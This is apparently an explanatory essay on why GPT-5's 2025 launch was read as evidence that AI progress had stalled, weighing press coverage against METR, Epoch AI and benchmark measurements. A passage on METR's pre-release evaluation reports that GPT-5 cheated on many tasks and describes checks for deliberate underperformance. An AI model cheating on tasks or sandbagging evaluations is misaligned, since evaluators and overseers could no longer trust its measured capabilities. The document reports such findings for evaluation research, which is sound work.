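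Developers also had fewer reasons to be annoyed, since they kept the old models and could use the reasoning model without the router. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Six months earlier, GPT-4.5 had cost 60 times as much for input and 15 times as much for output. A software company may want a model that is slightly better than o3 and much cheaper than GPT-4.5, even if that model disappoints someone waiting for AGI.

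### Why the name made the step look small

William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been a massive jump, and that "four to five was not noticeably better". Many people felt the same, but most of them were comparing GPT-5 with whichever model they had used the week before, rather than with the GPT-4 of March 2023, which was no longer available in ChatGPT.

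OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a technical document published with the release, pairs each new model with its predecessor. The fast model replaced GPT-4o and the reasoning model replaced o3. One early user wrote that the router seemed to choose between "4.2o and o3.1", which would have been reasonable names.

The scores OpenAI published for developers show how much of the improvement had come before August. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, represents the models that do not reason before they answer. The last column gives the share of the gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 that o3 had already achieved.

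| Test | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 | Share of gain already in o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 46.4% | 88.9% | 94.6% | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 88% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5.4% | 20.2% | 24.8% | 76% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 52.9% | 79.6% | 88.0% | 76% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54.6% | 69.1% | 74.9% | 71% |
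| τ²-bench telecom (customer service with tools) | 34.0% | 58.2% | 96.7% | 39% |

On five of these six tests, o3 had delivered between 71% and 88% of the gain. Wildeford thinks OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o1. The new version number would then have marked the big change in method, and the August release could have passed as a solid update. Instead, OpenAI released the earlier improvements under names that few people outside the field followed, and gave the name GPT-5 to the model that came after them.

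The table can also mislead. GPT-5 gained only 5.7 points over o3 on AIME because scores were already near the maximum, but it got about half as many answers wrong. It made a sizeable gain on the customer-service test, although it scored slightly below o3 on a related test about airlines. The original GPT-4 was weaker than GPT-4.1, so the total gain since March 2023 was larger than the table suggests.

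The size of the improvement also depended on which model a person had been using. Most of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing, and many had only ever used GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 offers its best coding performance yet* notes that free users could now try a reasoning model for the first time. When the router worked and sent them to that model, they got most of the gain in the table at once. People who wrote about AI for a living had mostly been using o3 since April, so they had little left to gain.

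The naming effect explains why so many people were disappointed, but it does not prove that progress was continuing at its old speed. A small improvement over a model as recent as o3 was consistent with both steady progress and a slowdown that had just begun. METR's measurement of GPT-5's 50% time horizon, 2 hours 17 minutes, favoured steady progress. It was somewhat below Wildeford's forecast but well within his range.

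## How press and commentators turned the launch into a story of stalled progress

From the day GPT-5 came out, journalists treated it as evidence about the whole field. By early September the idea that progress was slowing had appeared in specialist newsletters, science and general magazines, the financial press and the opinion pages of the *New York Times*. The writers relied on a few experts, who disagreed with one another, and on very few measurements.

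### The first days

On 7 August, Puck's reporter Ian Krietzberg described an industry-wide change "from giant leaps to incremental gains" in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*. This is a mild form of claim 1, that capabilities were improving more slowly. His evidence was the releases since GPT-4 and the first impressions of two academics. David Bader, who directs a data science institute in New Jersey, told him that the improvements were slowing down. John Licato, a computer scientist in Florida, had hoped for an advance such as much better video processing and thought the model should be called GPT-4.2. But Licato also said that science normally advances through small changes that add up, so he wasn't really complaining about the pace.

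Krietzberg himself gave competition as a reason for the smaller steps, saying it had pushed companies to release smaller upgrades more often. If each upgrade is half as large but upgrades arrive twice as often, progress has not slowed. Measuring the rate of progress requires dividing the size of a step by the time it took, and few of the writers who followed did this.

The same day, Marcus wrote in *GPT-5 hot take* that the model was not the huge leap people had long expected, that it was obviously not AGI, and that "AGI 2027" seemed more remote by the day. His longer essay two days later, *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* (2025), had more than 163,000 views within days. *'It's missing something'* (Milmo and Kerr, 2025), published in the *Guardian* on 9 August, reported experts' warnings that hype about AGI might be outrunning the science. That is close to claim 4, that systems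 of this kind would not soon reach AGI, and Altman had not said that GPT-5 was AGI either. CTech, the English-language site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, pointed to users' posts about wrong spelling and arithmetic, but the broken router had made that kind of evidence very unreliable.

On 11 August, the Edinburgh computer scientist Rovatsos (2025) made a more technical argument in *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?*, published in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. He considered the router GPT-5's main innovation and guessed that GPT-5 Thinking merely queried existing models repeatedly until they gave a better answer. He thought the router "may well be an admission" that large language models could not get much closer to AGI. His argument combined claim 4 with some of claim 1, and he offered both as possibilities.

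The guess rested mostly on OpenAI not saying how it had built the model. Rovatsos also thought the router passed questions to OpenAI's earlier models, but OpenAI described new models that replaced GPT-4o and o3. One of his own examples suggests a simpler reason for having a router. Someone planning a route on a complex map might find that checking another hundred alternatives improves the best one by only 5%, so at some point it makes sense to stop. A company with as many users as OpenAI needs a rule for when to stop, however good its models are. Altman gave a similar explanation. He said OpenAI was short of chips, so it chose to make a model that was cheap to run rather than a giant one that it could not offer to everyone. Altman would prefer this explanation to admitting that a giant model had failed, but it fits GPT-5's low price.

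The next day, Futurism's *Long Way to The Top*, an article about whether AI had peaked, quoted both Rovatsos and Marcus. It also cited a March survey of 475 AI researchers, who had judged AGI a "very unlikely" result of the current approach. The survey supports claim 4, but the researchers answered it months before GPT-5 was released.

In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus then cited Futurism and CNN as signs that the narrative was turning in his favor, and wrote that *The New Yorker* had "landed firmly on team Marcus". Newport, who wrote the *New Yorker* article, had interviewed Marcus for it. The coverage partly quoted the same people, so it offered less independent confirmation than a reader might have assumed.

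### New Scientist and the charge of unequal comparison

Around the same time, Alex Wilkins of *New Scientist* made claim 1 under the headline "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". His evidence was that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 on many benchmarks. The journalist Garrison Lovely asked him which benchmarks he meant, and reports the answer in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*.

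Wilkins acknowledged that models released years apart were hard to compare, and cited two tests, one of programming and one of broad knowledge called MMLU. The MMLU score had risen from 44% with GPT-3 to 86% with GPT-4. GPT-5 could not have repeated that 42-point jump, because only 14 points were left. The programming test had a similar problem. When Epoch AI instead compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with their predecessors, using tests that were prominent when each model came out, it found dramatic improvements both times.

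Lovely also argued more broadly that people were comparing GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, while they remembered GPT-4 as an advance over much older technology. GPT-3 had come out 34 months before GPT-4, and even the first ChatGPT ran on a model whose methods were nearly a year old. After GPT-4, competing companies began to release models almost as soon as they had trained them, so each new release looked unimpressive next to a recent alternative.

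This describes most of the disappointed users well, and probably many of the reviewers. Wilkins is an exception, having compared whole generations but made the mistake of using saturated tests. Lovely prefers to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4, but they came out 29 months apart, so the total gain would be large even if progress had slowed sharply in the last few months. The comparison refutes the view that little had happened since 2023, but it cannot rule out a recent slowdown. Lovely allows that GPT-5 "might represent a relative slowdown" from a ludicrous pace.

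### Newport's argument, premise by premise

On 12 August *The New Yorker* published Newport's "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", which gave the stall narrative its most complete argument. Newport repeated the argument on his own website and in an NPR interview on 23 August, transcribed in WUSF's *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI*. It runs as follows:

- A 2020 paper contained a curve that predicted how fast language models would improve as developers made them larger, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 fell right on it.
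- Some time after GPT-4, progress fell off the curve and became much flatter, at every major company.
- The companies therefore turned to post-training, which improves abilities that a model already has.
- So people should expect modest gains in the near future, not the leaps that executives had promised.

The curve is the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. Newport called it "very steep" on NPR, but it is shallow, and it predicts a model's loss rather than how clever or useful people will find the model. GPT-3 and GPT-4 may well have fit the curve, but that would not explain why they seemed such large advances.

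In these accounts, Newport cites no measurement showing that later models had a higher loss than the curve predicts, and companies seldom publish the figures needed to check this. The disappointments with Orion and GPT-4.5 are reasonable evidence for claim 2, about pretraining, but they could have happened even if every model's loss had matched the curve. He goes beyond that evidence when he says that progress itself had flattened, because o1 and o3 had brought large gains by other means.

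The argument depends mostly on its premise about post-training. Newport compared GPT-3 to a sedan and GPT-4 to a sports car, which post-training could only soup up. Lovely's history of the early models includes a counterexample. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions until OpenAI trained it further, and the result, GPT-3.5, was good enough to launch ChatGPT. Post-training therefore contributed a great deal to the change that made most of the public notice language models.

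One could defend Newport by replying that the necessary abilities were already hidden in GPT-3 and that post-training only brought them out. That may be true, but if post-training can turn a curiosity for researchers into one of the most popular products in the world, a company's reliance on it does not imply that its next improvement will be small.

Newport's description of the new gains as "focused" is better supported, since the improvements of 2025 were largest in mathematics and programming. But his metaphor is not evidence of whether those gains would spread to other work.

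His conclusion also depends on companies finding no further methods. On NPR he said there was no near-term route to the mass automation of office jobs that Amodei had warned of. Nobody had publicly shown such a route, but the same had been true of o1 until OpenAI released it.

Newport's best evidence concerns usefulness (claim 3). The NPR presenter asked him about a widely reported MIT study, which found that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. He said he was not surprised, because the models made things up and were too unreliable to control other software. The study came out within weeks of GPT-5, so it must have mainly described experience with earlier models. It fits his view that good test scores had not made AI dependable at work, but it could not show that improvement had stopped.

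One reader of Newport's website, a specialist in an obscure field, gave GPT-5 Thinking a puzzle from work and got confident nonsense with invented references, some attributed to that same reader. Another had seen large productivity gains from reasoning models. Newport's forecast was much milder than the title of his article. He expected AI to become more useful to ordinary people as companies put more effort into tools for particular jobs.

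### Four experts in the *Financial Times*

In mid-August the *Financial Times* published "Is AI hitting a wall?", with remarks from several well-known researchers. Their positions were quite different, but the headline could easily make it seem that they were all answering yes.

Marcus called GPT-5 a "central icon of the entire scaling approach to get to AGI" and said that the approach had not worked, which amounts to claims 2 and 4. He did not think the model was bad, and told Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, that he blamed the disappointment on the way GPT-5 "was sold, basically, as AGI". His view was long-standing. In 2012 he wrote in *The New Yorker* that deep learning was a ladder that would not reach the moon. But GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling, and Marcus could have made a stronger case with the much larger GPT-4.5. His complaint about the selling is also slightly unfair,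 because although Altman called GPT-5 "very A.G.I.-like" at the press briefing, he presented it as a step towards AGI.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared Marcus's view that large language models would not reach human-level intelligence, but he was much more hopeful about neural networks in general. For years he had argued for systems that learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data, rather than mainly from text. If language models stopped improving, LeCun would take it as a reason to build something else, so his version of claim 4 implies little about how far AI as a whole can go.

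Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, compared the situation with the 1980s, when an earlier AI boom collapsed because the systems did not make enough money. His worry was closest to claim 3, since it was about money and usefulness. An investment boom can collapse while the technology keeps improving, as happened with the internet after 2000. Russell had also warned for years that very capable AI could be dangerous, so he was an odd person to cite for the view that there was nothing to fear.

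Sayash Kapoor of Princeton was the only one of the four whose remarks rested on new tests of GPT-5. His group runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares how well AI models carry out multi-step tasks. The group found that GPT-5 repeatedly ranked in the middle but was fast and cheap to use. From this and the behaviour of AI companies, Kapoor concluded that the companies were coming to accept that they were building "infrastructure for products". He was describing what companies had chosen to work on, which is not one of the four claims. Getting similar performance for less money is also a kind of progress.

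Mowshowitz, who wrote the most detailed reply to the *Financial Times*, answered correctly that a company can sell products and pursue AGI at the same time. He added that profitable AI should, if anything, make AGI more likely. He also thought Kapoor was describing the version for ordinary ChatGPT users. That seems doubtful, because a leaderboard of this kind would normally use the developers' version, which had no router.

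### Two quotations that lost their other half

The article also quoted Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that chatbots like ChatGPT were "not going to get much better". In the same remark he said that AI models were "still getting better at a rapid rate", but the quote about chatbots, on its own, sounds like he is conceding claim 1. Mowshowitz takes Altman to have meant that casual conversation had little room left for improvement, while programming, agents and reasoning had plenty.

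The two halves of Altman's remark can be reconciled, since even a model ten times as capable cannot give a better answer than "Lima" when someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Peru. Altman had an interest in saying that his models were improving, so the remark is weak evidence that they were, but he was not admitting that they had stopped. At about the same time, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his prediction that the company would spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

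Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on readiness for AGI, had a worse experience. He had resigned in October 2024, saying that the world was not ready for AGI. The *Financial Times* at first quoted only his remark that it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on "abstract ideas like AGI". It left out his next sentence, which began with "but" and in which he warned that these technologies were "still proceeding very rapidly" and that current systems were very limited compared with what was coming.

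The shortened quotation made Brundage appear to support the article's premise, though he disagreed with it. He complained on X, where he posted the whole quotation, and the newspaper added the missing sentence. He said he had meant the first sentence only as diplomatic throat-clearing. According to Lovely, the newspaper did not mention the change in a correction. Lovely called the original cut egregious and suspected that the paper had chosen its story in advance. Mowshowitz gave the paper credit for restoring the sentence but thought that most readers had already seen the misleading version. Journalists shorten quotations every day, and neither account proves that the reporters meant to deceive anyone.

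Brundage then recorded a six-minute explanation of why people perceive progress so differently. Among models of a given speed and price, he said, improvement is steady. Someone who follows the free, fast models will see slower progress than someone who follows reasoning models, and progress is faster still among the most expensive models and those the companies have not released. This explanation fits the reception of GPT-5 well, and it means that most of the public were following the models whose progress looked slowest.

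### "AI winter" and "vibe shift"

An "AI winter" is a period in which interest in AI and funding for it fall sharply, as happened after the boom of the 1980s. On 18 August, in a column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), a site for financial advisers, a columnist asked whether one had arrived. The columnist used the term unusually, to mean a slowdown in "tangible progress" that need not reduce investment or hype. That is claim 1, perhaps mixed with claim 3. The evidence included GPT-5's tepid reception, OpenAI's decision to bring back its older models, and the jokes about "PhD-level" expertise. All three had happened, but they were better evidence of what users thought of the product than of what it could do.

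Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, took a narrower position. In April he had said that AGI would arrive "within three to five years". On 19 August he and Selina Xu argued in a *New York Times* opinion piece that it was "uncertain how soon" anyone could achieve AGI. They urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI, saying the fixation distracted companies from building useful technology. Their argument is at most a cautious form of claim 4, and one can accept it and still expect models to improve quickly. Schmidt's change of tone attracted attention because he had been so confident in the spring.

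By then sceptical headlines were common. In its 22 August newsletter, *“AI” skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025), the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which mocks AI hype, collected some that called AI a "mass delusion event" and "a big nothing". Several writers that month used the phrase "vibe shift", slang for a sudden change of mood, but applied it to different things.

In *The AI vibe shift is upon us*, CNN's Morrow (2025) described the shift as investors, businesses and customers having second thoughts after a run of stumbles in the industry, such as a hiring freeze at Meta. She thought it was too soon to declare an AI winter. Lichtenberg wrote on 24 August that the vibe was shifting towards a public backlash, with new slang for AI mishaps in customer service. The next day, Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, used "vibe shift" to mean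 that executives were backing away from talking about AGI. Besides Altman, she cited the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had called AGI overhyped.

Goldman linked the retreat to concern that progress was slower than insiders had claimed, and named GPT-5 as one of the biggest causes. Her article also gives reasons to be careful about that explanation. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft restricted Microsoft's access to future technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, so the word had legal consequences. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, accused Altman of avoiding the term to escape regulation. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler pointed out that some companies were still explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human. The terms executives use for their goal are therefore poor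 evidence of how close they are to it, and were equally poor evidence in January, when Altman was "confident".

In early September the *New York Times* published an opinion piece by Marcus. It brought the case he had been making on his own site for claims 2 and 4 to a much larger audience. One reader wrote to thank him, saying the piece summed up his longer discussions for lay people. His argument had changed little after GPT-5, but far more people were now willing to listen to it.

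### The "reverse DeepSeek moment"

Some commentators accepted that GPT-5 was a modest release but rejected the conclusion that progress had stalled. The technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote on 17 August that the model continued the steady improvement of the previous two or three years. Evans (2025) attributed the backlash to OpenAI's loose talk of superintelligence and to its choice of "5" over something like "4.6". He was himself sceptical of the hype about AGI and called superintelligence an essentially meaningless term.

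Mowshowitz tried to explain how so many people could be wrong at once by comparing the reaction with the DeepSeek scare of January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a reasoning model called R1, and many people concluded that China had caught up with the United States. Mowshowitz thought R1 was a good model but well behind the best. In his view, people overrated it because they had heard a misleadingly low figure for its cost, because its free app was pleasant to use and showed its reasoning, and because its timing made China's momentum look greater than it was.

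Mowshowitz called the reaction to GPT-5 a "reverse DeepSeek moment", arguing that people had made the same mistakes in the opposite direction. He said they believed OpenAI had spent far more on the model than it had. They formed their first impressions during the botched launch, often from the fast model alone, and earlier releases had already introduced the most impressive improvements. He feared that officials and companies would make bad decisions as a result.

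The comparison explains why a hasty judgement of GPT-5 was likely to be too harsh. It does not prove the judgement wrong, since a botched launch can coincide with a real slowdown. To argue that it was wrong, Mowshowitz relied on the informed opinions of people who had compared older models directly. Peter Gostev tried the oldest GPT-4 he could still get and struggled to find any interesting task it could do. The policy writer Dean Ball thought the improvement between April 2024 and April 2025 was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz accepted that progress might stall before AGI, and objected mainly to people who thought they now knew it would.

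He also quoted the commentator Daniel Eth, who noticed how much the story depended on one company. Eth suggested that if another laboratory soon released a model better than GPT-5, people might switch from saying that AI had hit a wall to saying that OpenAI had lost its lead.

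## What capability measurements showed in the second half of 2025

Most of the August coverage relied on impressions, although a measurement of GPT-5 was available at its launch. METR had tested the model before its release to judge whether it or its near successors might escape human control. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks that also affect how far one can trust the result. One was for deliberate failure, which would make the model look weaker than it is, and the other was for cheating, which would make it look stronger if unnoticed. METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not doing badly on purpose. The same review caught many cases of cheating. According to METR, several people review every suspicious attempt and correct its score before anyone calculates a time horizon.

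### How METR tested GPT-5

Kwa and colleagues describe the three collections that the 170 tasks came from. The first has 66 jobs that take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. The second has 97 tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. In one that takes about an hour, a programmer has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and then write a script that does it. The third has seven machine learning research problems that take eight hours each.

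To measure how long tasks take people, METR collected more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. It took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that took one programmer one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without human times, it used its researchers' estimates.

Wildeford reports that GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, with a range of 1 to 4.5 hours. On the same tasks, o3 had reached 94 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had reached 109 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and was inconsistent on the rest, so its 50% horizon does not mean that it had an even chance at every task of about that length.

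GPT-5's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 25 minutes, with a range of 8 to 65 minutes according to a comment in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. METR's slower growth rate implied a horizon of 26 minutes for August, and its faster rate implied 45. The estimate closely matches the slower rate, but the range includes both figures.

### Was the gain on trend?

Epoch AI compared the two generations using METR's figures. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second multiple is smaller, but GPT-5 had also had five months less, as Lovely pointed out in Obsolete. One can take the shorter gap into account by working out how long each doubling took:

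months per doubling = months between the models / log₂(multiple)

The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a smaller multiple than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 because the releases were closer together, but the rate of improvement was about the same. The 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took 34 months, which is 5.17 doublings at 6.6 months each. The 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months, which is 4.64 doublings at 6.2 months each. At the earlier pace, the gain over those 29 months would have been 21-fold.

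In January 2026 METR remeasured many of the models with 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the original suite. METR (2026) reports that the estimate of GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and that GPT-5's rose to 214 minutes, with a range of 117 to 480. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is therefore 61-fold, or one doubling every 4.9 months. METR did not retest GPT-3, so nobody can calculate the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on the new tasks alone. Combining the old figure for GPT-3 with the new one for GPT-4 gives 7.5 months per doubling, which would make progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 clearly faster, but this mixes two sets of tasks. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. Even if that had cut GPT-5's figure by a fifth, the doubling time would only have risen to 5.2 months.

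To look for a slowdown in the last few months before GPT-5, one has to start from a more recent model, such as o3.

| Step | Tasks | Horizon | Months between | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | original | 9 seconds to 5.4 minutes | 34 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | original | 5.4 to 137 minutes | 29 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | revised | 3.5 to 214 minutes | 29 | 4.9 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | original | 94 to 137 minutes | 3.7 | 6.8 |
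| o3 to GPT-5 | revised | 121 to 214 minutes | 3.7 | 4.5 |

The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 matched or beat the seven-month doubling trend. It was slower than the pace since the start of 2024, when time horizons on the original tasks had doubled every 109 days. At that pace, o3's time horizon of 94 minutes would have grown to about 193 minutes by 7 August, but GPT-5 reached 137. People who had come to see the recent pace as normal therefore had some reason to call GPT-5 a slowdown.

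The step from o3 to GPT-5 was a weak reason to think progress had slowed, because o3 itself was well above the long-run trend. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months before o3, the doubling time up to GPT-5 is 4.2 months. The error ranges of o3 and GPT-5 also overlap heavily, so comparing the two can hardly distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of seven. GPT-5 did, however, make the very fast progress that some people had hoped for in December look unlikely.

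### Two objections to the trend

The doubling calculation assumes that every doubling is equally hard, but Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 2 to 30 minutes was unusually easy. The horizon moved through nearly all of this range between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but through only the beginning of it between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose progress between 2 and 30 minutes counts for nothing. GPT-4's gain then counts only from 9 seconds to 2 minutes, or one doubling every 9 months. On the revised tasks, which Nguyen and Fithian also used, GPT-5's gain counts only from 30 minutes to 214, or one doubling every 10 months. With the original estimate of 137 minutes, it would be one every 13 months, a noticeable slowdown. The assumption is too harsh, since difficulty does rise a little between 2 and 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that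 horizons have grown exponentially. But the close agreement between the doubling times of 6.6 and 6.2 months is partly luck.

A more direct challenge came from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, who fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. An S-curve has an inflection point, where growth starts to slow down. The paper puts this point at 6 June 2025, two months before GPT-5's release. This seems to strongly support the claim that progress had stalled.

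Even if the S-curve is right, it supports the claim that progress had stalled less than it seems to. An S-curve rises fastest at its inflection point, which this one places near August 2025, so time horizons would have been growing at close to their fastest rate then, at least in minutes gained per month. An S-curve is also halfway to its ceiling at that point, and the best models then had horizons of about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200. METR had already estimated a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model that was not among the 15 used to fit the curve, though the range for that estimate goes down to 110.

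The two sides also measure a good fit differently. Ge and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest error in minutes, so GPT-5's two-hour horizon affects the fit far more than GPT-2's two-second one. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling the same weight. METR warns that S-curves are unreliable when the data cover only the early, rising part, because small changes in the data can then greatly change the estimated ceiling. A second model by Ge and colleagues illustrates the problem. It uses separate S-curves for basic ability and reasoning, and it puts the inflection point for reasoning a year later, in June 2026.

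Ge and colleagues call the recent gains "undeniable" and say they are not offering their own forecast. They want to show that METR's data are also compatible with progress levelling off soon. They are right, but this shows how little anyone can predict, not that progress had already slowed by August 2025.

### Saturated tests and unsaturated ones

HumanEval, the programming test that Wilkins of *New Scientist* cited, also contributed to the apparent slowdown because, like MMLU, it was saturated. GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was only 26 points, compared with 67 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but no model could have improved on GPT-4's score by more than 33 points.

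By then, HumanEval no longer ranked models sensibly. OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model released four months before GPT-5, had scored 99%, which was higher than GPT-5's score. At scores this high, the gap is more likely to come from differences in how people run the test and faults in a few of its questions than from GPT-5 being less capable.

Gains looked much larger on tests with more room for improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65% (OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5 was 74.9%). On a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3% in 2024, and OpenAI reported nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro.

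These comparisons have the opposite bias. Any decent new model will show a large gain on a test where the old model got almost nothing right. Epoch AI deliberately looked for widely cited tests from each period, "particularly those which the earlier version struggled at", to capture the progress that people perceived. Large gains in both generations were therefore likely.

Epoch AI called its approach naive and its choice of tests subjective. The comparison used percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 55% counted the same as one from 90% to 95%, though the second is probably harder. Epoch AI also lacked some scores for the original GPT-4 and substituted scores from later versions, one of them from April 2024, which would tend to understate GPT-5's gain. The comparison therefore cannot show which generation made the larger advance.

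### Where GPT-5 trailed

GPT-5 trailed Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to Chollet's visual puzzles, scoring 9.9% against about 16%. On the original version, *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports nearly equal scores of 65.7% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Grok 4. GPT-5 was much cheaper, at $0.73 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle against $2 to $4 for Grok 4, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*.

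GPT-5 scored below Claude Opus 4.1 in Epoch AI's own run of SWE-bench Verified. Kapoor's group at Princeton tested models on science, web, service and programming tasks. On 8 August, Kapoor wrote that GPT-5 "never tops agentic leaderboards", in a post collected in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*. The group's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, covers 21,730 attempts by nine models.

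Most of these results show where OpenAI stood among its competitors. When GPT-5 came out, Grok 4 was less than a month old and Claude Opus 4.1 was two days old. If a rival had just set a higher score, the field had still advanced. The right test of whether AI was improving was to compare the best model of August 2025 with the best model of a year earlier, regardless of which companies made them.

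One Princeton result that is harder to dismiss came from ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific work that the group added in September. Holistic Agent Leaderboard reported that o3 came first, ahead of its successor, GPT-5, and at a lower cost. The group ran GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting, so the result may understate the model's ability. Still, it fits the complaints of some early users that GPT-5 was no better than o3 for their work.

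### The acceleration that Epoch AI found later

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so its results depend much less on which ones are chosen. Epoch AI later found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration starting in April 2024. METR's horizons also showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, starting in October 2024.

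Nobody could have cited this finding in August 2025, because the data run to 17 December 2025 and the scale uses GPT-5 as one of its two fixed points. At the time, people had the hint in METR's paper that progress might have accelerated since 2024, mostly because o3 was so far above the old trend. That was weaker evidence, but it already counted against a stall.

Epoch AI's table of scores suggests that the slowest recent period was much earlier. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and 13 months later the best model scored 127.3, a gain of 1.5 points. Gates made his remark about a plateau in the middle of that period. Over the next 16 months, the best score rose by almost 23 points, reaching 150 with GPT-5. The early scores are very uncertain (GPT-4's range is 115 to 133), so one shouldn't make too much of the flat year.

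The index also contains some evidence that progress had stalled. GPT-5 scored 3.2 points higher than o3, a rate of about 10 points a year, compared with 17 a year over the full sixteen months. The best score then rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-5's release and the middle of November, so those who said in the autumn that nothing much better had appeared were correct. But frontier scores often rise in steps. After o1 came out in December 2024, no other model scored higher for almost four months.

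Claim 1, that capabilities had stopped improving or were improving much more slowly, was therefore wrong about software and mathematics, where the evidence was best. A milder version was defensible in August. The step from o3 to GPT-5 was smaller than the recent pace would have suggested, and no measurement was precise enough to tell whether this was the start of a slowdown or ordinary variation. In November METR called OpenAI's next major coding model an "on-trend" improvement, which made a slowdown less likely. (METR had done that evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text.)

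### METR's trial with experienced programmers

METR also produced the best-known evidence that AI was less useful than its scores implied. In a randomised trial of experienced open-source developers working on their own software projects, tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI tools. The developers believed the tools had made them faster.

Randomisation matters here because programmers might otherwise save AI for their easiest or hardest tasks, which would make the comparison unfair. The trial also shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time. This is a problem for both sides of the argument about GPT-5, since the enthusiastic reviewers and the disappointed users mostly relied on their own sense of how much it had helped.

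METR describes the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. The trial ended before GPT-5 came out and did not compare newer models with older ones, so it provides no evidence about claim 1. It also provides no evidence about beginners or people working on unfamiliar code.

The developers' familiarity with their own code partly explains why AI slowed them down, even though models in METR's other tests could do tasks that take a person an hour or more. Kwa and colleagues gave real repair jobs from METR's own software to outside contractors and to the software's maintainers, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR bases its task times on people who are new to the code, so a task rated at two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. If the maintainer spends ten minutes describing the problem to an AI and another ten checking its answer, the AI may save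 no time.

The quality of the code was a second problem. METR gave an AI agent a small set of tasks from the trial and assessed its code with automatic tests and a manual review. The code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed the review. A program can produce the right output and still lack documentation, ignore the project's conventions or be hard for anyone else to change. The project's owner would have to fix all of this before merging the code into the shared version.

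SWE-bench Verified also marks code by running tests, so its scores must overstate how often a model writes code a maintainer would accept. The trend can still be accurate if the share of passing solutions that are good enough to merge stays the same. If that share is one in ten, for example, a rise in the pass rate from 30% to 60% also doubles the amount of usable code. But the share might fall if training that rewards passing the tests teaches models to neglect everything else, or rise if better models also write cleaner code. METR's small experiment could not show whether the share had changed.

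### What the time horizon leaves out

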